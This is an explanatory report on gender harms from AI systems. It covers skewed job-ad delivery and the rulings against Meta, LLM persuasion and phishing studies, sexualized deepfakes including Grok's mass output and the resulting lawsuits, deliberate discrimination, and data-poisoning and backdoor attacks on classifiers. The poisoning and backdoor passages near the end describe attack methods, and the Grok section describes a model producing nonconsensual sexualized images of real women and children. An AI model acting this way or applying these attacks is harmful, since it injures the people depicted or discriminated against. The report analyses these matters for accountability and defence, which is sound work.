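For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads with identical audience settings. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience about 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one about 85% female. They also ran ads with stereotypically male or female photographs that were almost transparent. People saw a blank image, but delivery was still skewed, which indicates that Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures.

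A job ad can reach women and men unequally for reasons other than a stereotype about the job. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an ad for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach women and men equally. Fewer women saw it, mainly because other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach young women. An audit of who saw an ad can therefore show unequal delivery without establishing its cause.

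### The Dutch and French decisions on Meta

Global Witness, a campaign group, ran similar tests on Facebook in 2022 and 2023. It paid to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using gender-neutral pictures and wording, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. In the combined results, reported in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9% of the ad delivery for jobs such as mechanic went to men, and 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher went to women.

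Meta, which owns Facebook, already barred advertisers from targeting job ads by gender in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. The complaints were about how Meta's own algorithm then chose who saw those ads.

On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job ads to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, so the complainants did not have to show that anyone at Meta intended to exclude women.

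Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, reports that the institute treated showing job ads as a service under Dutch equal-treatment law. The institute found that the Global Witness tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also found that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps to neutralize it.

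Meta acknowledged that its algorithm can use gender data. The institute's reasoning concerns women whose interests differ from the average, since a woman who wants to be a mechanic cannot respond to a vacancy she never sees. Meta could argue that by predicting clicks it only shows people what interests them, and its predictions may well be right on average, but they can still be wrong for these women.

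Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Dutch decision is not legally binding, although a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Dotto also reports that Meta had changed its algorithm for employment, housing and credit ads in the United States after lawsuits there, but had not made the same changes worldwide. American and Dutch users could therefore have different protection on the same platform.

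France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the watchdog found indirect discrimination based on sex, recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory, and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta told Reuters that it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options.

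Together, the decisions provide much stronger evidence of harm in use than most chatbot experiments, because they involved real ads and real users. The decisions don't show how many women missed out on a job. The tests predate the decisions by two years or more, so they can't show how Facebook delivers job ads in December 2026.

### What a response reveals to the advertiser

A person who reacts to an ad may reveal to the advertiser how the platform classifies them. If an advertiser limits a shampoo ad to women and Sara comments under her own name, the advertiser can infer that the platform probably classifies her as a woman. That inference could be wrong, because she may have seen the ad when a friend shared it.

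*Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (Li, 2026) modeled this process for a more difficult attribute, an interest in health. Each simulation had 8,000 synthetic users and up to 160 ad campaigns. The advertiser knew each campaign's audience settings and could see the names of some people who interacted with it. It combined these clues to estimate who was interested in health.

After 160 campaigns, the attack reached an AUC of about 0.64, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen person with the attribute above a randomly chosen person without it about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal was limited because each user produced only about one visible interaction across the campaigns. The attack reached 70% confidence for about 17% of users.

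Narrowing the audience by combining three conditions didn't help the attack. The AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, because too few people saw and responded to the ads. The AUC was also 0.50 when the platform released only totals, but this was almost guaranteed because the attack needs records about individuals. The result supports hiding the names of people who interact with ads. It doesn't show how well the attack would work on a real platform, and Li did not test gender.

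### Does tailoring a message to gender make it more persuasive?

Tailoring can help only if women and men respond differently to the same messages. Suppose one version of a political message moves women's opinions by 6 points and men's by 4, and another version does the reverse. Sending everyone the same version produces an average change of 5 points in a group split evenly by gender. If the sender guesses gender correctly with probability p, sending each person the matching version produces

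6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p.

Perfect guesses give 6 points, guesses that are 79% accurate give about 5.6, and guesses that are 59% accurate give about 5.2. The gain is small even though the example assumes a sizable difference between women and men.

Experiments on personalized persuasion have had mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants came to agree more with its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without the details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human.

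In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to the reader. GPT-4 wrote messages for 8,587 people, using demographic and political details about some of them. Tailored messages changed opinions by 4.8 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people and found that personalization increased opinion change by less than one percentage point on average.

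The null result came from single written messages, while the positive result came from debates in which GPT-4 could adapt its arguments. That may explain part of the difference, but the larger experiments also used conversations and found only a small benefit. None of these studies isolated the effect of gender. In the debate experiment, knowing someone's political affiliation may have helped GPT-4 much more than knowing their gender.

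The evidence on fraud has the same gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. An AI system researched people online and wrote each of them a personal email. Of those recipients, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing emails.

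Scams that use personal details can be very effective, but the AI emails may also have been better written than the generic ones. The experiment did not compare versions tailored to women and men, so it can't show whether gender made a difference. A scammer might gain more from using gender to choose victims than from using it to change the wording, for example by sending romance scams only to accounts that appear to belong to older women. That would make the scam cheaper to run even if each message were no more convincing.

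## Sexualized fake images and harassment of real people

Making a sexualized fake image of someone takes only a photograph. Unlike a scam that targets people by gender, it doesn't require the victim to respond, and the victim may never find out. Most of the targets are women. In 2019, skewed training data could limit such an attack to women, but users' choices of whom to target now matter more.

### Sexual pictures of women in web-scraped data

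Developers train image generators on hundreds of millions of pictures copied from the web and the accompanying text. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) audited LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist captions. Even searches for harmless words connected with women, such as "aunty" or "Latina", returned explicit pictures. A search returns the closest matches, so these results don't show what share of the collection was sexual.

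The collection's makers had selected the pairs with CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into embeddings, keeping each pair whose two embeddings were similar enough. When Birhane and colleagues gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, a caption about a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored higher than one about an astronaut. The jumpsuit in the portrait is orange, which may explain some of the difference, but the example still illustrates how a filter can pass one model's associations into the data for the next.

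Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested nine language-vision models in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification Bias*. The models associated anger (effect size above 0.8) and sadness (above 0.5) more with photographs of fully clothed women than with photographs of partly clothed women. Captioning software built on such a model used words for emotions less than half as often for the partly clothed women. Both experiments compared women only with other women. In a third, which included men, the models associated sexual descriptions more strongly with pictures of female scientists, doctors and executives than with pictures of men in the same jobs.

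Such associations can affect pictures that nobody meant to be sexual. In December 2022, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä reported in *MIT Technology Review* that of 100 avatars an app had made of her, 16 were topless and another 14 wore very little. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a study by Hao and colleagues that found image generators sexualized people who looked female more often than people who looked male. Both results come from older generators.

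### Why DeepNude worked only on women

DeepNude was an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Samantha Cole reported on it for *Motherboard* in June 2019, and its developer withdrew it within days. The developer had trained it on more than 10,000 nude pictures of women. When Cole tried a photograph of a man, the app gave him a woman's anatomy.

Because DeepNude was trained on pictures of women, a user could not have used it to humiliate a male colleague. The developer told Cole that he had used pictures of women because they were easier to find online. That supply presumably reflects what people had wanted to look at, so even here the influence of the data is hard to separate from that of demand.

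Newer image generators learn from much broader collections and can sexualize men too, but most victims in the available counts are still women. This suggests that training data is no longer the main limit on who can be attacked, since the share of male victims should otherwise have risen considerably.

### Downloadable models of real people

Many developers release image models that anyone can download, modify and share. Hawkins and colleagues searched two public repositories for modified versions meant to depict a particular real person. On the larger one, they found 34,439 models that uploaders had labeled "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

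Researchers screened 15,349 variants of two popular model families by hand and identified 2,083 meant to depict real people. Of these, 2,008 (96.4%) depicted women, 74 men and one a nonbinary person. The researchers judged gender mainly from names. In a separate check, 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted women.

These are counts of models, and each model can produce any number of pictures, sexual or not. Uploaders labeled 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". The repository prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and could not tell how many downloads led to a sexual image.

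"Celebrity" was also a loose label. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

### Requests for images of private individuals

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan between January 27 and March 8, 2026. Using automated classifiers, they identified 15,902 images as sexualized fakes. They also counted all 8,203 videos, because they checked a random sample of 200 by hand and found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content. Of the 24,105 images and videos, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities.

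Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier research and describe a shift in targets from public figures to people in users' social circles. The comparison exaggerates the shift because the earlier research covered a site that allowed only celebrities as targets.

The 55.8% share of non-celebrities is also uncertain. The classifier that separated celebrities from other people was right on 88 of 100 test images. It labeled someone a celebrity only after a second check, so it may have missed some minor celebrities. If all its errors were missed celebrities, the share of non-celebrities would be about 44%.

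The requests are better evidence of what users wanted. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests, about 75% of which concerned people who were not celebrities. At least 22.6% of all requests got a matching picture or video in reply. Just 61 named users posted a fifth of all the items. Some of these users asked for the target's name and her relationship to the requester, which made it easier to connect the picture to her.

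Older methods needed many photographs of a person, which made celebrities the easier targets. Newer ones can work from a single photograph, so almost anyone with a picture online is at risk. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

### How many sexualized images did Grok make?

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can publicly ask it to alter a photograph. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. On December 31, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

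*The New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Elon Musk had sued over earlier research, each estimated how many of the Grok images were sexualized. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported both estimates in the *Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

| | *The New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days from December 31 | About 11 days from December 29 |
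| Images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What it counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of women, men and children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The longer period explains little of the difference, because applying CCDH's 65% to the *Times*'s 4.4 million images would still give almost 2.9 million. Sampling error explains even less, because a random sample of 20,000 would put the 65% within about one percentage point of the true figure.

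The difference in whom they counted matters more. CCDH's total would include the picture of Musk in a bikini, but the *Times*'s would not, because it covered only women. A third count suggests how much this affected the totals. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud examined 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and 81% of those people presented as women. If the same share of CCDH's sexualized images showed women, its total for women would be about 2.4 million.

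The rest of the gap probably comes from what each organization considered sexual. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear. The *Times* used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify images as sexual or not. It checked a selection by hand and called its estimate conservative.

Neither total is a count of victims. Both organizations judged finished pictures, so they couldn't establish whether a picture began as a photograph of a real person or whether that person had agreed to it. Either total could include a bikini picture that an adult asked Grok to make of herself or of an invented woman. Both totals also leave out anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

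The estimate for children is the least precise. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH found 101 sexualized images of likely children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and nobody could confirm the ages. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sampled images of children were still on X on January 15, at least a week after they were posted.

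X limited image requests to paying users on January 8, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, it said that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still allowed users to make sexual content. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says that Grok was only part of the problem on X and that the platform blocked research into such images by his organization, AlgorithmWatch.

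### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On January 23, 2026, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to stop these images, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). On November 23, Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits against several Musk companies, including SpaceX, X and Grok's developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

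Virginia and Oregon sued under consumer protection law, so they do not need to prove that each picture was illegal. The central allegation in the Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* is that the company failed to prevent nonconsensual sexualized images of people while promoting its products as safe. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) makes the same complaint about Grok and X.

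*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes the Virginia suit in more detail. The state alleges that the company removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users. It says Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. It also argues that limiting image requests to subscribers made the abuse profitable without stopping it, and that X's January statements about its new restrictions were misleading. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, the profits from the alleged violations and a court order against further ones. Oregon makes similar requests.

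SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", and that neither such content nor explicit images of real people made without their consent have a place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" who had found ways to misuse the tool, and said it had acted promptly to tighten protections and would keep working with the authorities.

The court has not yet tested these claims, and both suits rely heavily on journalists' investigations. The company's defense applies better to cases where a user bypasses a safeguard than to what happened in early January, when people openly asked a public account for these pictures and got them.

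### Harassment of journalists and politicians

Sexualized fakes are often part of a wider campaign of insults, threats and false stories. Researchers use the term "gendered disinformation" for false claims that exploit stereotypes about women to discredit a target, for example by portraying her as promiscuous or incompetent. In 2018, a fake pornographic video of the Indian investigative journalist Rana Ayyub spread online. She later wrote that she had become much more cautious about what she posted.

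Most of this abuse is text. In 2021, the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) published an analysis of several hundred thousand social media posts directed at Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. About 60% of the abuse attacked her professional credibility, and the rest was personal, often sexist or sexually explicit. A filter for sexual insults alone would have missed much of the campaign.

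UN Women's *Tipping Point* (2025) surveyed women who work as journalists, activists and human rights defenders in 119 countries. About 70% had experienced online violence related to their work, and 41% reported offline harm that they linked to it. Nearly one in four reported abuse involving AI. Among the journalists, 42% linked offline attacks or harassment to online abuse, compared with 20% in a 2020 survey by UNESCO and the ICFJ.

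These surveys reached people through professional networks, and participants chose whether to answer. Women who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to respond, while some of the worst affected may have already left public life. The percentages therefore can't be generalized to all women journalists. The apparent doubling since 2020 could partly reflect a change in who responded. The figures also cover only women, so they don't show how much more abuse women receive than men.

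The share involving AI is especially hard to interpret for text, because people who receive insults usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote them. UNESCO's *"Your opinion doesn't matter, anyway"* (2023) found in an experiment that language models could produce templates for harassing messages, but this doesn't show how much harassment comes from models in practice.

The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, searched deepfake websites in 2024 and found sexualized fakes of 26 members of Congress. Twenty-five were women, although men held more than 70% of the seats. About one in six women in Congress had been a target. The search couldn't cover private groups, so the true number may be higher, but missing cases seem unlikely to reverse such a large difference.

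### Stereotyped data, demand and missing safeguards

Stereotyped data best explains sexual images that nobody requested, such as Heikkilä's avatars. It explains deliberate attacks with current systems less well. The people who made the 2,083 models in the repository study started from general image models and chose whom to depict, and they chose women about 27 times as often as men. Cui and colleagues found an even larger imbalance on 4chan, where 98.6% of the explicitly sexual models of named individuals that users shared depicted female celebrities.

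Users' demand therefore seems to be the main reason that most victims are women. That demand explains the sudden increase on X less well, since many of the same people presumably wanted similar images in November. The change was that a free tool with few restrictions was available inside a large social network, and the network's owner publicized it. The number of images then fell when X began charging for access.

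That sequence is strong evidence that safeguards and ease of use affect the scale of abuse. But Musk's publicity may also have affected it, and the fad might have faded anyway. People who lost access to Grok may have kept making such images with other available tools.

### Filtering training data and blocking requests

Removing sexual pictures from training data can make a model worse at producing them, and is worth doing even if nobody misuses the model. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the much larger successor to LAION-400M, linked to more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse. The dataset's makers withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

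Filtering training data has a weakness when developers release the model for download, because users can train it further on the kind of content that was removed. According to Cui and colleagues, about two-thirds of the videos in their 4chan collection were made with a single open model, whose developers had reported filtering inappropriate content from the training data.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and check pictures before showing them. The Grok case shows that this can work quickly, but also that narrow rules fail. A ban on bikinis still allowed leotards, and restrictions on Grok's X account did not cover the app and website. Blocking does little about models that people run on their own computers, because they can leave out the filter.

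Repositories can delete such models, but often do so too late. Nearly all the explicitly sexual models that 4chan users shared were available from one archive. Of those, 63% had disappeared from their original repository at least once but could still be downloaded. Cui and colleagues conclude that repositories should do more to check models before publication.

People can also try to protect their photographs by altering them slightly before posting. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods in *BODYBENCH* and found that only one worked, under conditions nobody could rely on in practice.

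### Takedown duties and criminal law

The main US federal law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act makes publishing intimate images of someone without consent a crime, including AI-made images. Platforms had a year to set up a way for people to report these images. The Federal Trade Commission's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to report a platform to the agency if it has not removed an image within 48 hours of their request. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of the agency's advice, adds that the platform must remove copies too. In May 2026, the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

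The Act applies to publication, so someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it private does not break this law. Qiwei and colleagues note that the Act also requires an identifiable person and the exposure of particular parts of the body. Many of the bikini pictures in the Grok estimates would probably fall outside it. A picture can also reach a victim's classmates in minutes, long before the 48-hour deadline for removal.

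*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines whether the law had an early effect. The House of Representatives passed the bill on April 28, 2025, and one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed a week later. The researchers counted posts on three other websites from November 2024 to September 2025. They estimated what would have happened without the two events by combining activity in other pornographic sections of the same sites to match the earlier trend in fakes.

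Sharing of fakes did not fall below that estimate on any of the sites. Posts and requests increased, and the number of new contributors also rose on some sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved elsewhere. That is plausible, but activity on one site had started rising before the House vote. Image generators were also improving during those months, which could have increased the number of fakes without affecting the other sections. The data end eight months before the 48-hour removal rule took effect, so the study tests whether passing the law and closing one site deterred people, not whether the rule works.

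Some laws outside the United States go further. Britain already prohibited sharing these images, but Hawkins and colleagues describe criticism that the law did not cover creating them. Since February 2026, it has also been a crime there to create an intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. The media regulator, Ofcom, can act against websites that fail to deal with illegal content, and it had sent formal information requests to two of the three sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make sharing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime by June 2027.

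Minnesota has tried to prohibit the technology itself, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the state's law as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who strongly criticizes Grok and similar apps, argues that the law is so broad that xAI has a good case. A law against individual conduct avoids much of that problem, but the authorities first have to identify the offender. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them. Identifying people would be harder on the 4chan board, where about 91% of the posts were anonymous.

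## Making a decision system discriminate on purpose

When someone deliberately makes a decision system discriminate, the result can look just like carelessness, so they may not need the anonymous accounts that people who post fake images often hide behind. The person responsible might own the system and hide the aim in its design, or might be an employee, supplier or outsider who corrupts the training data for someone else's system.

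### Hiding the aim in the design

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, use the term "masking" for when a decision system's owner makes it discriminate on purpose. Anything that can make a system discriminate by accident, such as a prejudiced label or a proxy for gender, can also be used deliberately.

Suppose the owner of the firm in the earlier examples wants to hire fewer women. An explicit rule against women would be illegal and easy to find, but the owner could get a similar result with a rule that doesn't mention gender. Since 40 of the 100 women and 10 of the 100 men have a career gap, the owner could reject everyone with a gap and say that the firm needs up-to-date skills. That would leave 60 women and 90 men, making the women's selection rate two-thirds of the men's.

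The owner could also discriminate through the label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. A hiring model needs a definition of a good employee to learn from. If the owner defines it as someone who stayed for five years without taking extended leave, and women in the old files took more leave, the model will learn to prefer men. It may predict that label accurately, and an engineer who checks only its accuracy would then find nothing wrong.

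Making a decision system discriminate on purpose doesn't take much technical skill. But Barocas and Selbst thought discrimination from data mining was almost always unintentional, which is one reason they expected its source to be hard to explain to a court.

### Why intent is hard to prove

Another firm might adopt the same career-gap rule because its manager sincerely believes that skills fade. As with the prejudiced managers and the license requirement, an investigator could not distinguish the two firms from statistics alone. The investigator would need emails, design notes or testimony, and a careful owner would leave little such evidence.

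US law partly avoids the problem through disparate impact, a claim that does not require proof of intent. The applicant must show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and the employer must then justify it. Barocas and Selbst doubted that this would help much. An employer can defend a practice as a business necessity if it predicts how people will do in the job, and data mining is designed to find such predictors. The owner in the example might well find that career gaps predict the label, especially since the owner chose it.

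*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that disparate-impact law works better against algorithms than against human managers. In 2011, the US Supreme Court rejected a class action against Walmart that covered 1.5 million claims, because thousands of managers made their own decisions and the women suing could not point to a common practice. A model is a single practice, and an expert can rerun it without the career-gap feature, count how many more women it selects and check whether it becomes less accurate. If a less discriminatory version works and the employer refuses to adopt it, the applicant can win without showing why it refused.

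One objection is that language models give varying answers. Rozado's experiments, for example, found that the order of two résumés could decide the outcome. Kim and Eisler reply that patterns across many applicants remain stable even when single answers vary. They cite a study of about 361,000 résumés in which language models produced consistent gender and racial differences. Their reply seems right, but this stability only helps someone who can run the system or see its results. Kim and Eisler acknowledge that applicants often don't know that software screened them, and see only their own rejection. The man who brought the Workday case had applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's platform and was rejected for all of them, once in less than an hour.

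Parts of US law have also moved toward requiring intent. In June 2026, the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they made employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of likely intent. The opinion focuses on race, according to Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), but the same rules cover other kinds of discrimination. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) says that private and state-law claims survive. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue, but a federal agency is less likely to gather the data for her.

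Texas law prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact does not prove intent by itself, according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and only the state attorney general can enforce it, according to J. J. Keller. It covers the owner with the career-gap rule, but it would be hard to use without evidence of the motive.

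### Corrupting someone else's training data

Someone who does not own the system can use data poisoning to try to make it discriminate. The attacker wants a wide gap between women and men with little change in overall accuracy, so that the owner has no reason to investigate.

The attacker needs a way to add or alter training records. An employee, a data supplier or a contractor who labels the records might have one. If the system learns from what the public submits, anyone might. In Chan and Tong's experiments in *Adversarial Bias* (2025), the attacker could also read the existing training data but did not have to change the model's software.

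A check of average accuracy can miss the damage. Suppose, for example, that 100 women and 100 men apply, half of each group is qualified, and a classifier makes 20 mistakes both before and after an attack.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified women rejected | 5 | 10 |
| Unqualified women selected | 5 | 0 |
| Qualified men rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Unqualified men selected | 5 | 10 |
| Women selected | 50 | 40 |
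| Men selected | 50 | 60 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The attack moved the mistakes without adding any, but with 20 mistakes among these applicants, the two selection rates can differ by at most 20 percentage points. An attacker who wants a wider gap has to accept lower accuracy. The limit is looser when few women apply, because errors on a small group barely lower average accuracy, as with darker-skinned women in the face benchmarks.

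### What the poisoning experiments measured

Chan and Tong attacked four simple kinds of classifier, none with any fairness correction, to make them discriminate by gender. The training sets held 800 German credit records, 1,500 records about drug use and 5,771 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The main measure was the equalized-odds gap, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the larger of two differences between the genders, one in true-positive rates and the other in false-positive rates.

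When the researchers added as many poisoned records as there were real ones, the gap grew by between 0.16 and 0.83 across the twelve combinations of classifier and dataset, reaching the maximum of 1 in four of them. But accuracy also fell by between 18 and 42 percentage points in eleven of the twelve cases. Most owners would notice a loss that large before they put the system to use. In the remaining case, accuracy fell by only 4 points, but the gap also grew the least.

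These figures do not support the abstract's description of a small fraction of poisoned data that preserves performance. They come from doubling the training set, which would be hard to do unnoticed. With smaller amounts of poisoned data, the researchers' method still generally widened the gap more than earlier methods did. However, a weaker attack could be more dangerous if it reduces accuracy less. For one kind of classifier on the COMPAS data, an earlier method widened the gap by 0.67 and lowered accuracy by 13 points, while the new one widened it by 0.77 and lowered accuracy by 28 points. The gap is reported without a sign, so the results don't show whether women or men were disadvantaged.

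A backdoor attack is narrower and harder to notice, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) used this method on software that judges whether a film review is positive. They wanted the software to mark reviews that praised a male actor as negative, and chose men because they suspected that such models favor men by default. Their experiments used 50,000 reviews from IMDb, 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and seven kinds of model. The most advanced were BERT and RoBERTa, which are very small by the standards of December 2026.

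Altering 10% of the IMDb training data lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by only 0.4 points for BERT and 1 point for RoBERTa. Altering 3% was enough for the attack to succeed every time on both models. The abstract gives that 100% figure without exceptions, but at 3% the attack almost always failed on two simpler models. The attack always succeeded on an LSTM, another type of model, with the IMDb reviews but never with the shorter sentences. Nearly all the published success rates are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the researchers measured them on just 33 reviews.

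Whether the models learned a prejudice is less clear. When software reworded the IMDb test reviews, the success rate at 10% poisoning dropped from 100% to 13% for BERT and 11% for RoBERTa, so these models were mostly reacting to specific wording. The experiment also had no matching reviews about women, so it can't show that the models treated men worse than women.

An attacker may not need to change a system to make it discriminate. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, used biases already present in a deployed image classifier to sort faces by gender, though with only 64% to 66% accuracy.

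### Cases outside research

The evidence for fairness poisoning comes from experiments. Neither Chan and Tong nor Yavuz and Gursoy describe an attack on a system in use.

Of the cases Kim and Eisler mention, iTutorGroup comes closest to deliberate discrimination by a system's owner. The EEOC challenged an algorithm that automatically rejected the company's job applicants based on age, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. However, the software used age itself, so it was not masking, and the claim was not about gender. The accounts of Amazon's recruiting tool and Meta's job ads don't show that anyone meant to exclude women, so they are not examples of deliberate discrimination either.

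Few cases of masking are known, but this is weak evidence that it is rare, because a system's owner who hides deliberate discrimination well will appear to have been careless.

### Defenses and their gaps

An owner can keep records of where each piece of training data came from, who labeled it and who has changed it since. If women's selection rate drops after an update, engineers can remove one supplier's data, retrain the model and see whether the rate recovers. These records would not stop a trusted employee whose changes look routine. They would also not help against masking, because all of the owner's data can be genuine.

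Reporting error rates by group would expose the attack in the table, since the classifier rejected 20% of the qualified women and none of the qualified men. Chan and Tong likewise warn that their attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the group under attack. But this check requires test data that the attacker can't change. If the attacker has corrupted the test labels too, the rejected women will be labeled unqualified, and their rejections won't count as errors.

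An owner who chose a slanted label gets the same protection, because the system can have equal error rates for men and women when measured against that label. Selection rates are more useful here because they don't depend on the label. Neither measure is likely to reveal a narrow backdoor. If one woman in 100 has the detail that triggers it, rejecting her changes the women's selection rate by at most one percentage point.

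Audits need repeating because poisoned data can enter each time the owner retrains the model. An auditor who only swaps women's and men's names on otherwise identical résumés would miss the bias in the career-gap rule, because the rule treats a woman and a man with the same gap alike. Results for real applicants would show the bias. An owner who knows when the auditor is coming could also switch to a less biased version during the audit, which is a reason to compare the audit results with the firm's actual decisions.

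Giving outsiders access makes that kind of trick harder. Kim and Eisler propose letting testers send invented applicants through hiring software, as civil rights groups have long done with landlords. A federal court ruled in 2020 that using fictitious profiles in this way does not violate the main US anti-hacking law. Kim and Eisler also want employers to report the outcomes of automated decisions by protected group, and regulators to have a right to see aggregate results without seeing source code or trade secrets. Outcome reports could reveal gaps that testers had not thought to look for.

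All three proposals are designed to detect unequal results, which is enough for a disparate-impact claim but not enough under a law like the one in Texas. The report would show that the firm kept 60 women and 90 men, but an investigator would still need the owner's internal messages, or a record of the alternatives the owner rejected, to establish why.

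## Correcting a decision system by reweighting, constraints and thresholds

If an audit shows that a system selects too few women, engineers can change the training data, change what the training rewards, or change how the firm turns the finished model's scores into decisions. Each approach requires knowing at some stage who is a woman and who is a man.

### Reweighing the records

The firm in the earlier example hired 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Reweighing leaves these records unchanged but makes some of them count more than others during training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record the weight

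P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome).

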